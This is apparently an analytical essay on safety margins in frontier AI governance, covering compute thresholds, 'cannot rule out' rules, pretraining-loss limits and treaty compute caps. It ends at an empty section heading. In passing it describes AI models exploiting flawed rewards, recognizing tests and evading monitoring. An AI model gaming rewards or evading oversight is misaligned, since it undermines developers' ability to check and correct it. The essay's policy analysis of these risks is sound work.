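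OpenAI's list of changes doesn't explain why the company dropped the doubling rule, but *Updating our Preparedness Framework* suggests a reason. Advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and a compute-based rule would miss such improvements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, adds that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the compute thresholds in law.

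Google DeepMind's later versions also replaced the sixfold interval with a promise of regular testing. In version 3.0, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the company sets a "critical capability level" by mapping the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. This builds some caution into the baseline, because a model with those capabilities may still not cause harm.

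| Company | First policy | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | every 4× or 3 months, with a 6× buffer | Risk Report every 3–6 months, extra analysis of notable models |
| OpenAI | every 2× | tests before each covered release |
| Google DeepMind | every 6× or 3 months | regular tests, no stated multiple |

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, keeps the fourfold interval and combines it with a test at least every six months. It also requires a developer to show, before training a leading model further, that the next increase in scale won't take the model past a threshold for which the developer has no safeguards. An outside organisation must approve the argument. The developer therefore has to state how much growth its buffer allows before using any of it.

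### "Cannot rule out" as a margin

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a safety margin without using a number. Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold or act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic expected that there might be a long period when it couldn't show that models were close to a threshold but couldn't rule out the risk either.

On 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The model knew more about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than earlier ones, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make one. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection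 against theft of the model.

This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch. The margin also widens when tests are poor, because a vague test rules out less. Anthropic could accept this margin at this threshold because it could still sell the model. If the rule had forbidden release, the company would have had a much stronger incentive to conclude that it could rule out the danger. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as ruling out a danger.

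Anthropic's newer policy, version 3.4, doesn't apply the rule to every threshold. Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research met only if it determines that one of the two conditions holds, so if the evidence is unclear, it now treats the model as not having crossed the threshold by default.

OpenAI used the same phrase in August 2026 about Astra, a model still in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, after a few days of test results, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI tightened security around Astra and paused any work on it that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to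 Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level.

The rule put stricter controls in force on 7 August instead of 1 September, 25 days earlier. But there was probably no capability margin left. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been a level lower. Unless Astra improved a great deal during August, it had already crossed the threshold when the warning came.

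This matters because OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as at release. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days after the warning, still describes extending the framework as a future task. The company was also making up for gaps in its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

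By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for each stage of a model's life, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use and further safeguards at release. These can protect people even after a model has crossed a threshold, which a buffer can't do. But they protect only against what their designers foresaw, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed in July.

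### A hundredfold gap in risk

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed measuring the gap between safety levels in terms of risk. Its *Responsible Scaling* compares Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance and with the risks that other industries accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, the sources it surveyed put the maximum tolerable frequency between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion per year. The broadly acceptable frequency was generally a hundred times lower. IAPS tentatively suggested placing Anthropic's ASL-4 threshold in the maximum tolerable range and its ASL-3 threshold in the broadly acceptable range, and thought that Anthropic's actual thresholds probably allowed more risk than either.

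This proposal is attractive because its lower threshold gives warning while the risk is still a hundredth of the maximum. But the sources' figures for that maximum differ by a factor of a million, so the choice of maximum matters far more than the gap below it. IAPS wanted a government or industry body to set the maximum for everyone.

Turning such a risk into a test score is harder still. If the limit is one event in a million years, the highest figure for the lower threshold, and ten people a year would try to cause such an event with a model's help, the model may raise each person's chance of success by at most one in 10 million. If a company gave the model to 100 volunteers, set them a harmless stand-in for the task and saw all of them fail, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate was below about 3%, which is 300,000 times the permitted increase. The company has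 to bridge that gap with expert guesses about how many people would try and what else would stop them.

A gap in risk also translates into a gap in compute only if someone knows how fast risk rises. If risk grows with effective compute C as C^β, a hundredfold gap in risk corresponds to a compute gap of

100^(1/β)

That is 100 if β is 1, 10 if β is 2, and 3.2 if β is 4. Even without later elicitation, a hundredfold gap in risk would therefore last through a fourfold test interval only if β is below about 3.3. Nobody has measured β for any of the harms in these policies.

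METR's template avoids the conversion by using two scores for each dangerous ability. Below the lower score, the developer is confident that the model lacks the ability. The higher score is the developer's best guess at how a model with the ability would perform. The gap between them is a buffer that outsiders can see, but someone still has to choose the scores. For its simplest tests, METR left them blank for developers to fill in.

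A test can also be too easy to measure the full extent of a model's ability, in which case a perfect score gives only a lower bound. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was also worried that the model had seen the material before, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

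### Sudden jumps

All of these buffers rely on models approaching a threshold in steps smaller than the buffer. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new models, questioned this assumption in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Anthropic had judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below its higher biology threshold, the one for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that tests of this kind would give warning of a sudden jump in capability.

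Past results suggest that a single new model can pass a warning threshold by a wide margin. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, METR lists reference scores of 79% for human experts, 57% for GPT-4o and 73% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. If a developer had set its warning at 59%, 20 points below the experts, GPT-4o would have scored just under it, and about four months later o1-preview would have exceeded it by 14 points. Astra's move from one of OpenAI's levels to the next also took a single model.

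Testers measured the jump in both cases, and in Astra's case they did so before release. Testing before release can therefore protect the public from a sudden jump if the company is willing to delay release while it builds safeguards. It doesn't protect against what a model does during training or against theft before release, so for those dangers a company needs safeguards in place one level early. One reasonable minimum buffer is the largest jump the company has seen so far between successive models, multiplied by an allowance for later elicitation.

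## Proposed limits on pretraining loss

A compute threshold's safety margin shrinks as developers find ways to train more capable models with the same compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Because loss measures the result of pretraining, such a limit wouldn't loosen as pretraining became more efficient. However, it wouldn't account for progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows at what loss a model becomes dangerous.

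### How loss is calculated

At each step in a text, a model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a tester who shows the model the first three words of "I really like chocolate" and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over every token in the test, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token.

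Suppose a model gives the right tokens in a very short text probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Its loss is

(0.22 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.07

A better model, which gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, has a loss of 0.74. Researchers also call this loss the average log-perplexity. A loss of L means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−L), which is 34% for the first model and 48% for the second.

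Suppose one developer reaches a loss of 0.80 with 10^26 FLOP and last year's methods, and another reaches it with 10^25 FLOP and better data. A compute threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP covers only the first, while a loss limit treats both the same. Unlike effective compute, a loss limit doesn't require anyone to estimate efficiency gains. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests how much a plain FLOP count can miss.

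Developers can't plan a model's loss as exactly as its compute, but they can forecast it from smaller training runs. They can also measure the loss during training and stop when it reaches the limit.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on company code that had been kept out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) says fluent conversation arrived with GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives 0.76 as the level at which a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

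| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model behind the mathematics results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects major new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki thinks surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction. He doesn't know which ones will appear at a pretraining loss between 0.68 and 0.70, and warns that companies may not be testing for them. He also expects today's methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well in that range, and models to recognize tests more often.

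He therefore wants developers to commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and they would then set a new limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

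The companies' own buffers are meant to last until the next round of tests, while this limit would stay in place until safety research catches up, however long that takes. Pachocki gave no figure for the first limit and didn't say who would decide whether developers had reached the milestone.

### How fast loss is falling

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

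A margin in loss is the difference between two loss values. If the margin is m and loss falls by r a year, the margin lasts m / r years. A margin of 0.02 therefore lasts about 11 months at the old rate and just under seven weeks at the new one. Developers starting at a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in two years and nine months at the old rate, and in less than five months at the new one.

The new rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the online forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If that is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide. Loss fell by 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and the model with a loss of 0.76, or roughly 0.06 a year. At that rate, a margin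 of 0.02 lasts about four months.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different doubt, that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this is possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens in 2024, when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. The change could distort the flat part of the curve, but it doesn't explain a steep fall in 2026.

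Ord also pointed out that OpenAI measured loss on code, while developers have been putting more code into their training data. A model could therefore improve faster on the test than on everything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages and miscellaneous text for 19 models whose parameters are public. The three measures agreed closely, which is some reassurance, though none of OpenAI's leading models was among the 19.

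Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, adds a little more evidence. It runs from the first Claude in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is significantly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. A steep fall at a second company makes it less likely that OpenAI's test set alone explains the steep fall in OpenAI's curve.

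### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's chief science officer published that curve as part of a reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that it doesn't register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures that set OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's own index of capability:

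| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

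An outside index also shows capability and loss changing pace at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Anyone watching only loss would have missed that acceleration, and the index shows no break in 2026 to match the one in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR researchers' hypothesis for the gap, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss is measured one prediction at a time, so it can't show how much a model gains by working through a problem at length.

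Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He predicted his 19 models' scores on Epoch AI's index from their losses and release dates. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. A cap on loss would thus at most halve the speed of progress, leaving 52% of it (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If a dangerous capability were 10 points away, it would arrive in about 17 months with the cap, instead of about nine.

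Those models came out between January 2025 and July 2026, when reasoning training was improving quickly. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Under a cap, companies would also move people and chips into post-training, so the remaining progress could be faster than he estimates.

Kaplan also fears that shift because reinforcement learning may be more likely than pretraining to produce a model that acts against its developers' intentions. A model can learn to exploit a badly designed reward instead of doing the task. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The concern is reasonable, but companies were already expanding reinforcement learning rapidly without any cap, so it is unclear how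 much a cap would add to that growth.

Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements and lists progress outside pretraining as a difficulty. Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. As with loss, no one knows at what level any of these becomes dangerous. Kaplan offers to share data on them with OpenAI and others.

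### How developers could shift the number

A developer can raise a model's loss without making the model weaker. Kaplan mentions doing this by changing the training method or the test format. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), by Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an extreme case. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but the model could still be extremely capable.

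Subtler versions would work too. Suppose that one token makes up 1% of the test text and the model normally gives it a probability of 0.5 when it is the right answer. If the developer trains the model to give it 0.0001 instead, the loss rises by

0.01 × ln(0.5 / 0.0001) ≈ 0.085

That is more than the whole distance from 0.76 to 0.68. The developer could then restore the token in post-training.

Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to see whether its loss drops suddenly. Honest developers pose a harder problem, since they might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to use data that happen to raise its loss on the test.

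Even developers acting in good faith can't simply compare scores, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose that two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 100 for each. One company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170. Their losses per token are

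100 / 130 = 0.77 and 100 / 170 = 0.59

Only the second company has crossed a limit of 0.70. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to correct, and they are right, since an auditor can divide the loss by the number of characters instead.

Differences in training data are harder to remove. Patel and Han had trained their small models on different datasets, so they refused to compare them by loss on a fixed text and used capability tests instead. A model whose training data resemble the test text will have a lower loss on it without being more capable in general. Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two loss curves fall but not the loss values themselves.

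Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test set. It would have to keep the text secret, since a developer who knew it could avoid similar training data to keep its measured loss high. Until that test set exists, limits could probably be based on each company's own loss curve. For example, a rule that a company's new model can't have a loss more than 0.02 below its previous model's doesn't depend on what competitors measure.

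### Unused progress behind the limit

A loss limit stops developers from training a better base model, but they can still research how to train one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays this point from Anthropic's reply. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of methods that developers have found but not used. If someone steals the methods, or a company breaks the agreement, progress could quickly return to near its original path.

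Suppose the limit holds for a year in which better methods and more chips would otherwise have lowered loss by 0.156. When the limit ends, a developer could plan a single training run that goes 0.156 below it. If the danger point were 0.02 below the limit, that run would pass it by 0.136, and nobody would have trained a model between the limit and the danger point that might have given some warning.

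Better pretraining moves the danger point closer to a compute threshold. With a loss limit, the danger point stays where it is, but a developer would need less time to reach it. If gw is right about OpenAI's two stalled years, the steep fall of 2026 is an example of what happens when unused research reaches a training run all at once, even without a legal limit.

Pachocki's successive limits would help with this if each allowed only a small fall in loss, because developers would have to use the stored progress in steps and study each model before going on. But a thief, or a company that had left the agreement, would not take small steps.

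Larsen and colleagues conclude that the proposal is worthwhile but incomplete, and worse than some alternatives. Nearly every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, a store of unused capacity that allows faster progress later. A company that moves chips away from research can move them back, and one that delays releases still has stronger models internally. An overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a version that also restricted research on pretraining methods. They also find it plausible that today's base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and a limit on pretraining loss would not prevent that.

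### What margin is possible

For a compute threshold, a margin of 10 at least has a clear meaning. For a loss limit, even the size of a margin is uncertain. Some text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor that no model can get below, and Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the difficulties. Suppose that loss above the floor E falls with effective compute C as C^(−α), as in the earlier scaling law. Going from a loss of L₁ to L₂ then takes more effective compute by a factor of

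((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

With α set at 0.1 for illustration, the distance from 0.76 to 0.70 is worth very different amounts of compute:

| Floor E | Increase in effective compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4-fold |
| 0.5 | 14-fold |
| 0.6 | 110-fold |

The loss at which models become dangerous is no easier to find. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki extrapolated his window of 0.68 to 0.70 from recent progress, and he presents it as a forecast of major capabilities, which may or may not be dangerous. A regulator could instead start from a model that people judge harmless, as toxicologists start from a harmless dose, but loss is a poor scale for that. Judging GPT-4o harmless would have been little evidence that o3 was too, because o3 had practically the same loss but scored 22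 points higher.

The margin that developers can set is one of time. If they need T years to build the monitoring that Pachocki wants, and loss falls by r a year, the limit has to be r × T above the level they are worried about. With 0.70 as that level and six months as the time needed, the limit comes out at

0.70 + 0.156 × 0.5 ≈ 0.78

at the recent rate, 0.73 at the average rate since GPT-3.5, and 0.71 at the old rate. OpenAI has already trained a model at 0.76. If loss keeps falling as it has since February 2026, a six-month margin therefore requires developers to stop lowering loss now, which is the simple version of the proposal that Larsen and colleagues assessed.

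## Treaty proposals that set the limit below today's models

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs smaller than many that companies have already completed. People have used models of that size without catastrophe, so the limit would start from a tested baseline, unlike the current legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. But a low limit is harder to enforce than a high one, and its safety margin also shrinks as AI methods improve, so the treaty would restrict AI research as well.

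### What the treaty would forbid

One proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit their code and data in advance and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty's technical body could request copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

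A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is aimed at models built before the treaty. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, but they could stop people from modifying them heavily.

The 10^24 FLOP limit predates MIRI's draft. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) recommended it as the starting point for a moratorium, to be updated as techniques changed. The largest model of that year had used about 50 times as much compute. The limit is now much looser because training has become more efficient. Even if efficiency only triples each year, a 10^24 FLOP run in late 2026 can achieve as much as a run with about half that model's compute could in 2023. Other drafts are even looser. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes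 one by Bilge that would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and reserve anything above 10^23 for a joint international laboratory.

### Why MIRI chose 10^24

The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They write in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that nobody knows how much compute building one would take. Scaling laws don't help much, because they assume methods and data stay the same.

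MIRI sets its proposed treaty limit relative to existing frontier models, which it believes "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". It places the limit well below them partly because governments would probably need one or two years to bring the treaty into force, and AI methods would keep improving in the meantime. The other reason is that the frontier may already be close to danger, since companies can no longer rule out that their models would help a novice make biological weapons, and OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

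MIRI compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. The comparison leaves out the benefits lost by stopping, though MIRI accepts elsewhere that too low a threshold would give up a great deal of value. It would allow models somewhat better than today's if it knew how far away superintelligence was. It also calls its proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP a gamble, because that much compute might be enough to build superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty starts.

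### How long a hundredfold distance lasts

The models that Scher and colleagues named for comparison used only 4 or 5 times the limit of 10^24 FLOP, but they were slightly behind the frontier. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, put that year's frontier models at 10 to 100 times the limit. Public figures for 2026 conflict. David Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit, while Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit. A hundredfold gap between the limit and the leading models is a reasonable middle value.

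The table shows how long that distance would last without restrictions on research, at three of the yearly rates from the earlier estimates, and how much of the distance would remain when the treaty took effect.

| Gain per year | A distance of 100 lasts | Left after a one-year delay | Left after a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 33 | 11 |
| 10 | 2 years | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | about 18 months | 5 | 0.25 |

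At the two higher rates, a two-year negotiation would use up the whole margin before the first inspection. Part of it may already be gone, because MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from May, keeps the November 2025 thresholds, and half a year at the tenfold rate shrinks a margin by a factor of 3. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, and the July 2026 version repeats this.

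Whether frontier models can serve as a harmless baseline depends on the harm. No existing model seems able to destroy humanity, so even the newest models can be the baseline for superintelligence, but Astra showed that they can't be the baseline for hacking. With the older GPT-4o as the baseline, the limit of 10^24 FLOP has a guaranteed margin of about 2 at the end of 2026 if efficiency has tripled each year, and only about 0.1 if it has grown tenfold each year.

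### Why the treaty restricts research

Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because inspectors have to watch smaller groups of chips as methods improve. The treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100s unmonitored. If efficiency tripled each year, a single H100 could do the work of those 16 after two and a half years. If it grew tenfold each year, this would take about 14 months. After that, inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

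Limiting compute would not by itself stop the research. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much hardware went into developing each. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than 8 H100s, and the treaty leaves 16 unmonitored. The estimates omit failed experiments, so the true requirements may have been higher, although researchers with few chips would also have used them more sparingly. Hardware requirements are rising, and if the trend continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s to develop. Limits on hardware would then slow research more.

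The treaty would therefore ban or supervise research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many sites. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. Inspectors would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and check that declared training runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. They concede that a handful of people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary hardware would be much harder to find.

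Some research would probably leak through. Suppose a share f of the usual progress continues, counted on a logarithmic scale. A margin M then lasts

T = ln(M) / (f × ln(g))

years, where g is the yearly gain without restrictions. For a margin of 100, this gives:

| Share of progress that continues | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.4 years | 4 years | 3.1 years |
| 25% | 17 years | 8 years | 6.1 years |
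| 10% | 42 years | 20 years | 15 years |

Scher and colleagues think the halt may have to last for decades. If progress would otherwise be tenfold a year, governments would have to prevent about 93% of it to make a hundredfold margin last 30 years. If the treaty started a year late with only a tenfold margin, they would have to prevent about 97%.

Progress may also leak in one large step. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. An advance of that size would reduce a 100-fold margin to about 14-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the same change cut compute by a factor of about 350 at the scale of 2023 training runs, which would be enough to eliminate the margin. The technical body would test declared models to see whether thresholds needed lowering, but those models could use only approved methods, so the tests would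 show little about what a secret project could do.

### Sixteen chips for two years

A secret project also needs chips, and the lower the limit, the fewer it needs to break it. Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach 10^24 FLOP, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, and drew up a timetable for finding them:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have found it |
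|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 730 days | year 2 |

The timetable leaves almost no margin, because at each of these sizes authorities would find the cluster at about the time it could finish a forbidden run. If they had to lower the limit tenfold because of leaked research, a hidden cluster of 100 chips could exceed it in 12 days, long before day 100.

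Satellites can pick out the largest data centres, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 chips can be found and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A cluster of sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own one. MIRI admits that it probably can't monitor clusters of that size reliably, but argues that someone might notice a run of 730 days, which would be unprecedentedly long. This offers some reassurance about a single cluster, but is less reassuring if a government hides several.

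MIRI acknowledges that monitoring favours a higher limit, because 100,000 chips are much easier to notice than 1,000, but it gave this little weight. A reader of MIRI's post on LessWrong objected that enforcement should come first. The reader argued that if 10^20 FLOP (about 27 hours on one H100) were enough for superintelligence, nobody could enforce a limit below that, and the world would need a plan that didn't depend on one. The objection is sound for limits that low. At 10^24 FLOP, enforcement is difficult but still slows down anyone who cheats, and raising the limit to make cheating easier to detect would allow training runs that a cheat would otherwise have to hide.

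### Lost benefits and the models that stay in use

A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so the ban would reach well beyond the largest companies. Nobody could build a better general-purpose assistant by training a larger model, and the world would lose whatever that assistant might have done for medicine or science. MIRI's proposal would partly offset these losses by letting the technical body authorise larger runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and by letting people keep using every model made before the treaty, however large.

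The second remedy makes the treaty much less burdensome but leaves a large gap. The margin applies only to new models, so it does nothing about the dangers of old ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much. According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by March 2026, months before the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic had a model that could hack as well as a nation state. If the treaty took effect now, people could keep running such models.

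Scher and colleagues foresaw part of this when they wrote that governments should stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which is far more intrusive. An existing model that can do AI research would also undermine the research ban, since inspectors can interview 5,000 engineers but can't check every copy of a model.

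The post-training limit closes the gap only partly. Heim and Koessler roughly estimate that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while using about 1% of the compute used in pretraining. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, 1% is 10^23 FLOP, which is the permitted amount. The improved model would match one trained with 50 to 200 times the banned amount. However, its developer has probably made many of those improvements already, and inspectors would have to approve the run.

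### Aguirre's higher caps

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would set the limit a thousand times higher. The example rules in the *Appendixes* to his essay ban training above 10^27 FLOP and running an AI faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips. They also require American developers to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

Aguirre relies on liability for systems below the caps. The developer of a highly capable, general and autonomous system would pay for any harm it caused, even if the developer had not been careless. A developer whose model stayed at least ten times below both caps would face only the ordinary rule, which usually requires the victim to prove fault. Companies would therefore have a financial reason to keep their models that far below the caps.

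Aguirre's proposed cap is much easier to police. Stricter verification would begin at clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, which would need about 32 years at full speed to reach the cap. Aguirre also counts compute more strictly than European law does, by including a larger model's training compute in the total for any model distilled from it.

The proposal's margin is weak. The cap was probably above every existing model when Aguirre proposed it in early 2025, so no tested model could serve as its baseline. A tenfold yearly gain would also cancel the tenfold distance within a year. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models might already qualify for the lighter liability, depending on how they were distilled and how fast they run, even though some of them advanced the frontier. A company could also keep a model just under 10^26 FLOP, as Nvidia kept its chips just under the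 chip limits.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) concedes that better algorithms may require a lower cap, which an international agency could impose, or may make compute largely irrelevant. Aguirre also doubts that any compute limit would prevent dangerous human-level AI unless the limit were quite low, so the caps mainly guard against runaway superintelligence.

### Thresholds that move

A third design would set two thresholds that rise slightly every day on a published schedule, so that a pause would not end in a sudden jump. Inspectors would watch every run above the lower threshold, and runs above the higher one would be illegal unless a large majority of an expert board and all the governments agreed. If a discovery reduced the compute needed for a given capability, the board could quickly vote to lower both thresholds.

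The margin shrinks faster under the schedule than under a fixed limit. If the thresholds rise by a factor of 1.5 a year and efficiency triples, the margin shrinks by a factor of 4.5 a year between votes, and a hundredfold margin lasts about three years instead of four. The board would have to cut the thresholds by a factor of 4.5 every year to keep the margin constant.

The board can vote only on discoveries it hears about, and a company with a secret method would have good reason not to disclose it. Much of the recent progress has also come from better data, in steps too small to count as discoveries. A board that waited for breakthroughs could therefore miss most of the loss in safety margin.

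If the parties can't agree, the margin shrinks under both designs, though in different ways. Under the moving schedule, the limit keeps rising. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold at once in an emergency, but after 30 days either the United States or China can veto the change and restore the old figure. A schedule that lowered the limit each year by the expected efficiency gain, unless the parties voted to stop it, would make the cautious outcome the default, but the ban would reach smaller and smaller clusters.

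## Calculating a margin from its parts

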